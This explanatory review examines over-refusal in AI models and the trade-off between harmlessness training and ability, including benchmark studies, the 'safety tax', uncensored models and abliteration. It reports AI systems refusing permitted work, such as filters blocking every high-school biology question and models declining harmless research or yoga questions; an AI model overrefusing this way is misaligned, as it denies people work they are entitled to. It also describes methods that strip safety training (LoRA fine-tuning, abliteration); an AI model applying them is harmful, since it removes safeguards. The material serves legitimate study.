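A filter that blocks a high-school biology question lowers a benchmark score without preventing any harm. Developers measure this over-refusal with sets of harmless prompts, and the results depend heavily on the prompts they choose. Anthropic tested its models on acceptable requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% and Opus 4.8 refused 0.35%. By this measure, the filtered model was one of the least restrictive Anthropic had tested.

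A small self-published test by seconds0 had very different results. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The blocked questions included all 15 from high-school biology and 11 of the 15 from virology, but none from mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The sample deliberately included subjects close to biology and chemistry, so the 36% rate doesn't apply to MMLU as a whole. But blocking all 15 high-school biology questions is unlikely to be chance. The filters also blocked more questions from high-school biology than from virology, so they were not separating questions by how dangerous they were.

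The two tests probably measure different things. Anthropic's policy areas include violence and self-harm, which the new filters don't target. Anthropic also ran its safety tests of Fable 5 with the switch to Opus 4.8 active, so a harmless prompt that Opus 4.8 answered may not have counted as refused. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report false-positive rates on benign prompts alongside results on shared benchmarks, which would make mismatches like this one easier to spot.

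The June scores also predate a change to Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic promised fewer interruptions for people interpreting lab results or learning biology. Researchers seem to have gained less. In LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused every long-horizon task and nearly all tasks on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks.

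One explanation is that filters respond to vocabulary. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave models routine research tasks and "red-team" tasks with a concealed hazard. Models that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (r = 0.91), which LatchBio attributes to technical words that appear in both. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because it would also appear if some developers set a lower threshold for refusing anything biological.

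### Refusing more and refusing the right things

A low refusal rate can also be bad, because some biology questions are dangerous to answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio benchmark with separate prompts to test whether models answer dangerous questions and whether they refuse harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when the asker is a member of the public, including 249 about catastrophic harm and 149 about legitimate research that somebody could misuse. It should answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness so that a model can't succeed by reacting to alarming words.

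BioTIER scores its prompt sets separately. If it pooled them into one score, a model that refused everything would get 73% and one that answered everything would get 27%, even though neither could tell the prompts apart.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers, released between 2022 and 2026. On the prompts a model should refuse, refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points across models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its own model refused 64.6% of these prompts, the second-highest rate among the 13 models it compares, so it still answered about a third of them.

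A jury of three language models assigns the Beam score and counts an answer as a refusal if it offers only general background or safer alternatives. Users in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred this kind of vague answer to an open refusal. A jury that counted only open refusals would give the same model a lower refusal rate.

A second comparison, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), covers only biological research. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ only in whether the target protein comes from an ordinary human source, a risky microbe, or a toxin or tightly regulated pathogen. In May 2026, 19 models each received all 141 prompts five times, with the same neutral instructions. Their strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% (about one refusal in 705 answers) to 94.6%.

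The developer explained much of the variation in refusal rates. The odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 78 after accounting for the small number of models from each company. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals (99.8%) carried the same policy code, so Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the route requests take to the model, not to its weights. The Anthropic models in this comparison were older than Fable 5, so API users were already running into such blocks before June.

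A high refusal rate didn't mean good judgment. The researchers measured how well each model separated the risk levels with Youden's J, which for refusals is

J = (refusal rate on risky prompts) − (refusal rate on harmless prompts)

J measures how well a model's refusals separate risky prompts from research it should help with. Perfect separation gives a J of 1, and a model that refuses both kinds of prompt at the same rate, such as 95%, gets zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky prompts, so it was apparently refusing more of the research it should have helped with.

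J depends on how the prompts are labelled, and the label on the riskiest group in *RefusalBench* is open to dispute. These prompts are about designing proteins that bind to a toxin or a pathogen's proteins, which could be a step towards an antidote. A vaccine researcher might reasonably prefer a model with a low J that answers all of them. The strict refusal rate also doesn't capture partial help. Nine of 18 frontier models often hedged on the riskiest prompts and then helped.

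Some trade-off between answering toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones may be hard to avoid. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench, which found across 32 models that those blocking more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. They also cite *FalseReject*, in which training on structured reasoning reduced over-refusal without making models less safe, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

Over-refusal lowers completion rates more when a task has many steps. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design workflow ends the run. If a model refused 5% of steps at random, it would finish about 60% of ten-step runs (0.95¹⁰). Real refusals cluster by subject, so some projects would run without interruption while others would stop immediately. On ABLE, an earlier test of models using protein-design software, three of six frontier models refused every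 task.

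## Whether harmlessness training weakens answers to ordinary questions

Unlike safety filters, harmlessness training changes the same weights a model uses to answer questions about algebra or chemistry. The training could make the model decline more questions, answer ordinary ones less well, or both.

Suppose a model answers every question before the training, with accuracy a₀. Afterwards it declines a share r of the questions and gets a share a₁ of the rest right. If the declined questions are about as hard as the others, its score falls by

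r × a₀ + (1 − r) × (a₀ − a₁)

Safety training can lower a model's score by making it decline questions or by making its answers worse. Only the second is a loss of ability, but the usual definition doesn't separate them. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines the "safety tax" on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score between the start and end of safety training. By that definition, a model that could still solve every problem but declined some of them would count as having lost reasoning ability.

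### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability on ordinary tasks that a model loses through alignment training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) with the first study of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found that preference training lowered scores in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. But preference training teaches much more than refusal, so those losses can't be attributed to harmlessness training alone.

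For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants with and without harmlessness data. Crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), the helpful-only assistants learned only from the helpfulness choices, and the helpful-and-harmless assistants learned from both sets.

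Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted when they trained preference models, which are reward models fitted to people's choices. A model trained only on helpfulness choices or only on harmlessness choices did much worse than chance on the other set. Training on both sets largely solved this, especially for large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on the helpfulness choices fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

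Some early assistants took harmlessness too far and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmful prompts. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answer, the data also contained no examples of a very good response to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The evasive answers made the assistants less useful, but they don't show that harmlessness training reduced the models' knowledge.

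Small models lost accuracy on seven standard benchmarks after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it contained a few. Bai and colleagues call the improvement an "alignment bonus".

However, the main benchmark comparison is with the raw pretrained model, not with the helpful-only assistant, so learning to follow instructions could have raised scores by more than harmlessness training lowered them. The helpful-only and helpful-and-harmless assistants were compared mainly through crowdworkers' votes, and the results are ambiguous. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless assistant to professional writers 56% of the time and the helpful-only one 51%, a result that Bai and colleagues say doesn't fit their other ratings. They also note that the human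 feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones.

### The Safety Tax experiments

The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-Instruct. Reasoning training had made the model better at maths and science, but it had also raised the rate of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful test questions from 16.7% to 60.4%.

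The researchers then fine-tuned all of the model's weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful request is followed by the same one-line thought, that the model should not answer, and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons about the request at length before it responds. Neither run included general training.

| Test | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
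|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered the average score by 31 points, leaving the model below the 40.8% that Qwen-32B-Instruct scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered it by only seven points but left the model much less safe than short refusals did. The seven-point loss is also less certain because it includes a ten-point drop on AIME, which is only three of that test's 30 problems.

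Huang and colleagues repeated the science test on two more reasoning models. Training on short refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered one model's score by eight points without making the model any safer, and lowered the score of the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by one point, or about two questions.

They did not count how many benchmark questions the models declined. If s1.1-32B had declined a random half of the questions and answered the rest as well as before, it would have averaged 31.7%, very close to the 32.5% it scored after DirectRefusal. That refusal rate is plausible, because when Xie and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter version of the model the same kind of training, it refused about half the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous. The wording of its maths answers also overlapped little with the wording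 before training. Xie and colleagues attribute this to stock safety phrases, so the model may have declined some maths problems too.

But declining probably doesn't explain the whole loss. The smaller model's MATH500 score fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. If its answers had been as good as before, it would have had to decline 87% of the maths problems, far more than the share of XSTest prompts it refused. Training on ten short refusals made the model refuse nearly as many XSTest prompts as training on 1,000 did, but its reasoning accuracy kept falling as examples were added, from 56.6% with 100 to 16.4% with 600. If refusals explained the whole drop, most of it should have come with the first few examples. Counting refusals on the maths problems would show how much of the loss they explain.

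### Why short refusals might damage long reasoning

Huang and colleagues suspected that safety training damages a model less when the training examples resemble the model's own output. SafeChain, whose examples came from a closely related model, did the least damage to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

Xie and colleagues tested this idea by having the 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. Its average over four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original short refusals, but only to 48.7% after training on the reworded ones, with almost the same gain in safety. At 32 billion parameters, the average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples and to 60.1% with the reworded ones. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model generate its own safety examples, and reports reasoning comparable to that of a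 reinforcement-learning baseline on a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

These results support the explanation but don't rule out others. Rewording may also have replaced the fixed one-line thought with something longer and more varied, so the extra reasoning could explain the benefit. Results also vary a good deal between runs. Two experiments by Xie and colleagues with 600 original examples gave accuracies of 16.4% and 29.0% for what seems to be the same setup.

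A second explanation is that the model learns to skip its reasoning. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four open models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones. In some runs each refusal followed brief reasoning, and in others the reasoning section was empty. The table gives the average over two maths tests and a coding test.

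| Model | Before safety training | Refusals with short reasoning | Refusals with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4% | 59.7% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5% | 75.3% | 54.4% |

The drops in the last column are the clearest evidence that safety training can worsen answers to ordinary questions. After training without reasoning, the two larger models refused only 3% to 4% of harmless XSTest prompts, so they are unlikely to have declined many maths or coding problems.

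The damage varied by model and task, though. Qwen3-14B's coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its MATH500 score barely changed. The 32-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, but its coding score didn't fall at all. A general loss of reasoning ability would presumably have lowered both scores in each model. The models may instead have stopped reasoning on certain kinds of prompt, in which case they would still have the ability but users would get worse answers.

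A third explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning changes far more of the model than a refusal requires. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested it with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of weights W, the result is

W′ = W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank r, limits the number of independent directions in which training can change W. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the DirectRefusal data on models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models became about as safe as they did with full fine-tuning and kept nearly all of their reasoning ability, with slight drops such as the 14-billion-parameter model's on coding. A rank of 1 was enough.

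They also offer a proof for a simplified case, in which a linear model learns a new task after an old one. Under their assumptions, the error that low-rank training adds on the old task is at most roughly

C × (r − r₀) / d

Here r₀ is the smallest rank that can represent the new task, d measures how many directions the old ability is spread over, and C is a scaling constant. Refusing seems to need very few directions and reasoning a great many, so the bound is small. Full fine-tuning in the same model produces an error of at least C, which wipes out the old task. Real models aren't linear and lose much less than that, so the theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

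The theory also implies that low-rank training should help less when the ability being preserved is simpler. Consistent with this, low-rank training failed to give a good trade-off on a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on instruction following. But that model was both smaller and of a different kind, so it's unclear which difference mattered. An unchanged reasoning score is also a good result only if the model has learned to refuse. In one low-rank run by Xie and colleagues, the model kept its reasoning ability but became no safer.

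### Safety data during pretraining

Developers can also introduce safety data long before the model becomes an assistant. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of text. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For some models, they also tagged harmful text.

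One model trained on this safety data from the start of pretraining, a second from 20% of the way through and a third from 60%. Until then, the second and third trained only on text that had passed a safety filter, and a fourth model trained only on such text throughout. General training on web pages, code and maths continued alongside the safety data.

| Safety data starts after | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA (facts) | GSM8K (school maths) | Average of the other five |
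|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 48.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 47.5% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 48.4% |

Introducing the rewritten text earlier in training did no visible harm, and the average score rose slightly because of gains on TriviaQA and GSM8K. Sam and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the rewritten text. The rewritten pages also keep facts that a filter would remove, which may be why the models that saw them earlier did better at trivia.

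The experiment does not include a model pretrained on ordinary unfiltered text, so it shows that safety data can be introduced early without lowering scores, but not that the resulting model is as capable as one pretrained normally. A model that solves only 5% to 7% of school maths problems is also too weak to reveal damage to long reasoning.

To measure over-refusal, the researchers gave the models harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset and had GPT-4o-mini sort the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. These categories usefully separate declining from answering badly. With ordinary text generation, models that saw safety data from the start or after 20% of training complied slightly more often.

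The result was different with SafeBeam, which generates several drafts at once and drops those likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. Models with an earlier start refused somewhat more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers was helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to use the tag more precisely. But SafeBeam may instead have blocked more of the prompts that the models would have answered badly.

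The timing of safety data in pretraining affected safety more than ability. With ordinary generation, models first trained on safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were often the most resistant to harmful requests. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best. Average benchmark accuracy differed by less than two points across these starting points.

### When a loss of ability appears

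The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they trained their models in very different ways.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Safety training | General training alongside | Ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | Preference training | Yes, on helpfulness | Lower in small models, the same or higher in large ones |
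| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Safety examples only, all weights | No | 7 to 31 points lower on average for s1.1-32B |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Refusals with reasoning, all weights | 100 harmless examples | From 5 points lower to 2 points higher |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 7 to 14 billion | Short refusals, low-rank | No | Close to the original |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Safety data in pretraining | Yes | No loss from an earlier start |

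Huang and colleagues found large losses at 32 billion parameters, where Zhang and colleagues found none as long as the refusals included some reasoning, so size doesn't account for the differences among reasoning models. A more likely cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Huang and colleagues used a rate ten times the one that worked best for Zhang and colleagues, who found that higher rates markedly reduced reasoning scores.

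Mixing general training data with the safety data probably helps prevent the loss. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new skills overwrites old ones, and notes that developers usually mix in general examples to prevent it. The Olmo 3 recipe mixes its safety data with many general examples, whereas the Safety Tax experiments used safety data alone. But the low-rank results show that a model can keep its reasoning even when trained only on refusals.

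Harmless examples in safety training seem to affect how often a model refuses more than how well it answers. When Zhang and colleagues left out their 100 harmless examples, the 7-billion-parameter model refused up to 54.7% of harmless XSTest prompts, but its maths and coding scores stayed close to the original model's. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that adding harmless prompts to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model cut its refusals of plain harmless requests from 32–36% to 14–17%. Researchers who study jailbreaks have also trained models to refuse one harmless topic without lowering their accuracy on others.

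The evidence for a true loss of ability is strongest when researchers fine-tune all the weights of a finished reasoning model on refusals with little or no reasoning. High learning rates and a lack of general training make the loss more likely. Bai and colleagues also found losses in small models after preference training, though they didn't isolate the part due to harmlessness. None of these experiments shows a large loss when refusals are a small part of broader training, which is closer to how developers build their assistants. But none compares a current frontier model with its own helpful-only version on ordinary benchmarks, so a loss of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

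## What further training to remove refusals does to ability

Training refusals out of a model might restore some of the ability it lost during harmlessness training, or it might do more damage because it changes the weights again. People who publish uncensored models tend to expect them to be more useful, but measured ability changed little in some models and clearly fell in others.

### Why a little training is enough

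A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining and learns to refuse afterward, from far fewer examples. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) cites work suggesting that safety behaviors, such as refusal, sometimes depend on only the first few tokens of an answer.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

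If harmlessness training mainly changed the first few factors, so that replies to harmful requests open with an apology, then the later factors still reflect what the model learned in pretraining. In that case, further training only has to change how the reply begins and doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming.

An experiment by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fits this explanation. They froze the model's original weights and trained a low-rank correction, after which the model almost never refused. Even with the original weights frozen, the correction could have interfered with the model's knowledge, so a benchmark is needed to check whether its ability survived.

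### The makers' case

In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Eric Hartford gives four reasons for publishing models without refusals. Countries and political or religious groups have different values, and he sees no reason for them all to inherit OpenAI's. Refusals interfere with legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderous villain. Owners should control the software they run: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Finally, anyone who wants to add their own rules to a model needs to start with one that follows instructions and has no rules yet. Hartford accepts that a popular public chatbot should refuse dangerous requests.

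These are arguments for a model that does more of what its owner asks and is easier to steer. None of them implies that the model would answer ordinary questions more accurately, and Hartford reports no benchmark scores.

According to Hartford, many open models refused because their makers had trained them on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals. He removed those refusals from the training data, along with answers he considered biased, and repeated the original training on what was left. His models started from the pretrained model, so they never learned those refusals. But the maker of one retrained WizardLM model writes on Hugging Face that there is no "truly uncensored" model, because the underlying LLaMA model has ethical beliefs of its own.

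### Llama 2 and GPT-4 in 2023

Two studies from 2023 removed refusals from finished chat models and then ran standard benchmarks to check general ability. The main aim of both was to show how easily safety training can be removed.

Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's Llama 2-Chat. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 95% of 783 harmful prompts, and the retrained one refused fewer than 1%. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) retrained GPT-4 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The share of 59 harmful prompts that it answered rose from 7% to 95%.

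| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 62% | 63% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | MMLU | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 | AGIEval (human exams) | 53.3% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4 | WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K (school maths) | 37% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU | 69.0% | 68.7% |
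| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AGIEval | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WinoGrande | 54.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 2% | 3% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that removing the protections did not make the models less useful. This slightly overstates the result for GPT-4, whose scores fell by 0.7 to 3 points on all four benchmarks in the table. Its score rose from 98.5% to 99.6% on a fifth test, but that test measured only how informative its answers were, regardless of whether they were true, and a model can improve on such a measure just by refusing less often.

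Zhan and colleagues trained GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on answers from a weaker model, an uncensored version of Llama 2. Imitating those answers could have slightly lowered GPT-4's performance without affecting GPT-3.5's. But the differences are small and the study reports no error margins, so chance could explain them equally well.

Neither study could have detected every kind of damage. In most of these benchmarks, the model chooses between short answers, which it can do well even if its longer reasoning has become worse. The maths scores don't show whether that happened. GPT-3.5 could certainly solve more than 2% of school maths problems, so its score probably reflects how the test was run.

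### Zephyr and its filtered data

The best-known claim that fewer refusals improve performance comes from Hugging Face's description of zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The company writes that removing the alignment in the model's training datasets raised its score on MT-Bench and made it more helpful. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10.

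In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first trained a model on 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5. The model got capital letters wrong and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. To fix these problems, they corrected the capitals and filtered the conversations for helpfulness, which left about 200,000.

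The filtering removed a great deal besides refusals, so the gain may have come from better style or from dropping weak examples. Zephyr-7B-β scored 7.34 and the previous version 6.88, but Hugging Face doesn't report how much of that difference came from the filtering.

A model can score higher than another on chat but lower on tests of knowledge. Zephyr scored above Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench (7.34 against 6.86) but below it on MMLU (61.4% against 69.8%). Llama 2-Chat 70B was ten times Zephyr's size and had much more safety training. Tunstall and colleagues note that Zephyr was also much worse than proprietary models at maths and coding.

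### Reasoning models in 2025

Harmlessness training has done the most damage where models write out long chains of reasoning, which the 2023 models did not do. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) tested newer reasoning models modified to no longer refuse. They call these models helpful-only, but models that outsiders modify and release publicly are usually called uncensored. The table shows scores before and after refusals were removed for three of the models, all based on Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

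| Model | Refusals of harmful prompts | IFEval (following instructions) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | LiveMathBench (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89% → 0% | 70.9% → 70.0% | 66.9% → 62.6% | 87.1% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% → 0% | 73.2% → 69.9% | 60.3% → 59.1% | 81.6% → 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 0% | 71.1% → 68.6% | 57.6% → 51.5% | 75.0% → 63.3% |

Zhao and Dong describe the loss of general ability as minor. That is fair for the 14-billion-parameter model, but the smallest of the three models lost almost 12 points in maths. The maths test has only 64 problems, which each model attempted four times, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. However, GPQA has 448 questions, and all nine ability scores in the table fell.

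These losses must come from worse answers rather than more refusals, because a model that refuses none of 100 plainly harmful prompts is unlikely to start refusing science questions. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B lost about 11% of its original accuracy. For questions of that difficulty, removing refusals would increase the number of correct answers only if the original model had refused more than about one in nine. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about one in fifty.

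It is harder to say why ability fell, because Zhao and Dong mention only a "relatively simple recipe" and don't reveal whether they trained the models or edited the weights. If they trained them, the losses resemble those in the Safety Tax experiments, where Huang and colleagues taught reasoning models to refuse. Training would then damage long reasoning whether it added refusals or removed them, and the likely cause would be careless retraining of a finished model. The losses also don't rise or fall steadily with model size, since the middle-sized model lost least in science and maths.

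Perplexity, an AI search company, had a narrower aim with R1 1776, released in February 2025. It further trained the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity reported that the new model matched the original in maths and reasoning. Standard benchmarks contain few questions about Chinese politics, so answering more of them could barely raise the model's scores. The matching scores are therefore evidence that the training did little damage, but they come from the company that made the model, and they don't show what happens when someone removes refusals of every kind.

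### New data or missing refusals

Many models that refuse less have also been trained on a large amount of new data, and a higher score may come from that data. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of "neutrally-aligned" models from Nous Research. The two larger models were built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Qwen3-14B. They were trained on about 5 million examples, 3.5 million of which contain written-out reasoning.

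Hermes 4 may refuse less than Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, but it was also trained on millions of worked solutions that Meta's version was not, so a higher score on a maths test could come from either difference. Some of the new data also resembles the tests. Teknium and colleagues trained Hermes 4 on instructions of the type used in IFEval, so a better IFEval score wouldn't be evidence that refusals had limited the model's ability.

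Training changes unrelated to refusals can affect scores substantially. The smallest Hermes 4 model often reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering, including on 60% of the problems in a coding benchmark. Teknium and colleagues trained it further to teach it when to stop reasoning. Its coding score rose from 28.6% to 42.5%, while its score on one competition maths test fell by about two points. A reader who compared only the original Qwen model with the finished Hermes model might attribute the coding gain to Hermes's neutral alignment.

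### How much safety scores vary

Claims about uncensored models depend on measuring how much less the model refuses and how well it still performs. The refusal measurement is less stable than it looks. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained two small open models further on harmless questions and answers, and tested 150 saved versions. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

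The score rose substantially in every case, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. But it rose by different amounts when the researchers repeated the same training with a different random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

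Five tests of the same model gave different results, which generally varied more after training. Making word choice more random raised the Llama models' average score but made no clear difference to the Mistral models' score. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after the same kind of training, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its harmfulness score rose much less. They conclude that the loss of safety comes mostly from the new content rather than from the training process itself.

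The rise may have another explanation. The researchers describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the plain pretrained versions. A pretrained model often fails to fulfill a request because it hasn't learned to answer requests. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise would come from the models learning to follow instructions, which they would hardly learn from training on their own answers.

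A model can also comply with a request and do it badly. One Llama model and one Mistral model were asked for insults to use against a relative, and both gave answers that counted as fulfilling the request. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the Llama model scored 0.04 and the Mistral model scored 0.90. Two uncensored models with the same refusal rate may therefore differ greatly in what they provide.

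### A comparison that would separate the two

To isolate the effect of missing refusals, a researcher would train two copies of the same model on the same new data, with refusals left in for one copy and taken out for the other. Both copies should see the same number of examples, because a shorter training run could itself change the scores. Then

effect of missing refusals = score without refusals − score with refusals

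Suppose the original model scores 70% on a benchmark, an uncensored version trained on new data scores 74%, and a copy trained on the same data with refusals included scores 75%. The uncensored version's four-point gain did not come from removing refusals, because the new data raised the score by five points and leaving out the refusals lowered it by one.

When the starting point is a finished chat model, the comparison copy's training data has to include enough refusals to keep it refusing, since even harmless training can weaken refusals. The researcher would also need several training runs of each copy, as Fraser and colleagues recommend for safety tests. If repeated runs differ by two points, a one-point effect could easily be chance.

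Hartford's method comes close to this design because he repeated the original WizardLM training and changed little except to filter the data. Scoring his models and the originals on the same benchmarks, and counting the questions each declines, would test the makers' case more directly than comparing either with a model trained on different data.

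## What deleting the refusal direction does to ability and judgement

Abliteration deletes a single direction from a model's activations, so it ought to do less damage than retraining the model to stop refusing, which changes many things at once. The first benchmark results suggested that it did almost no damage. Later tests with harder questions found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than a quarter of a model's accuracy. Edited models have also made different decisions from the originals on a task that neither ever refused.

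### Finding and removing the direction

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues gave each of their 13 models harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get an arrow that points from "harmless" towards "harmful", then scaled it to length 1. The result is the refusal direction r.

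To remove r from an activation x, they computed

x′ = x − r (r · x)

Here r · x is the amount of x that lies along r. If r points along the first of two axes and x is (3, 4), then r · x is 3 and x′ is (0, 4). The part of x at right angles to r doesn't change.

Subtracting the direction at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it to the activations made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Since the direction affects refusals both ways, it must be part of what causes them. Abliteration builds the same subtraction into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent.

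Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction after its effect, and caution that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple description. They chose it from many candidates, partly because removing it had little effect on other behavior, which may help explain why they found mild side effects.

### The 2024 benchmark results

Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on the models before and after the edit. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family. MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC tests school science, GSM8K tests school maths, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions.

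| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
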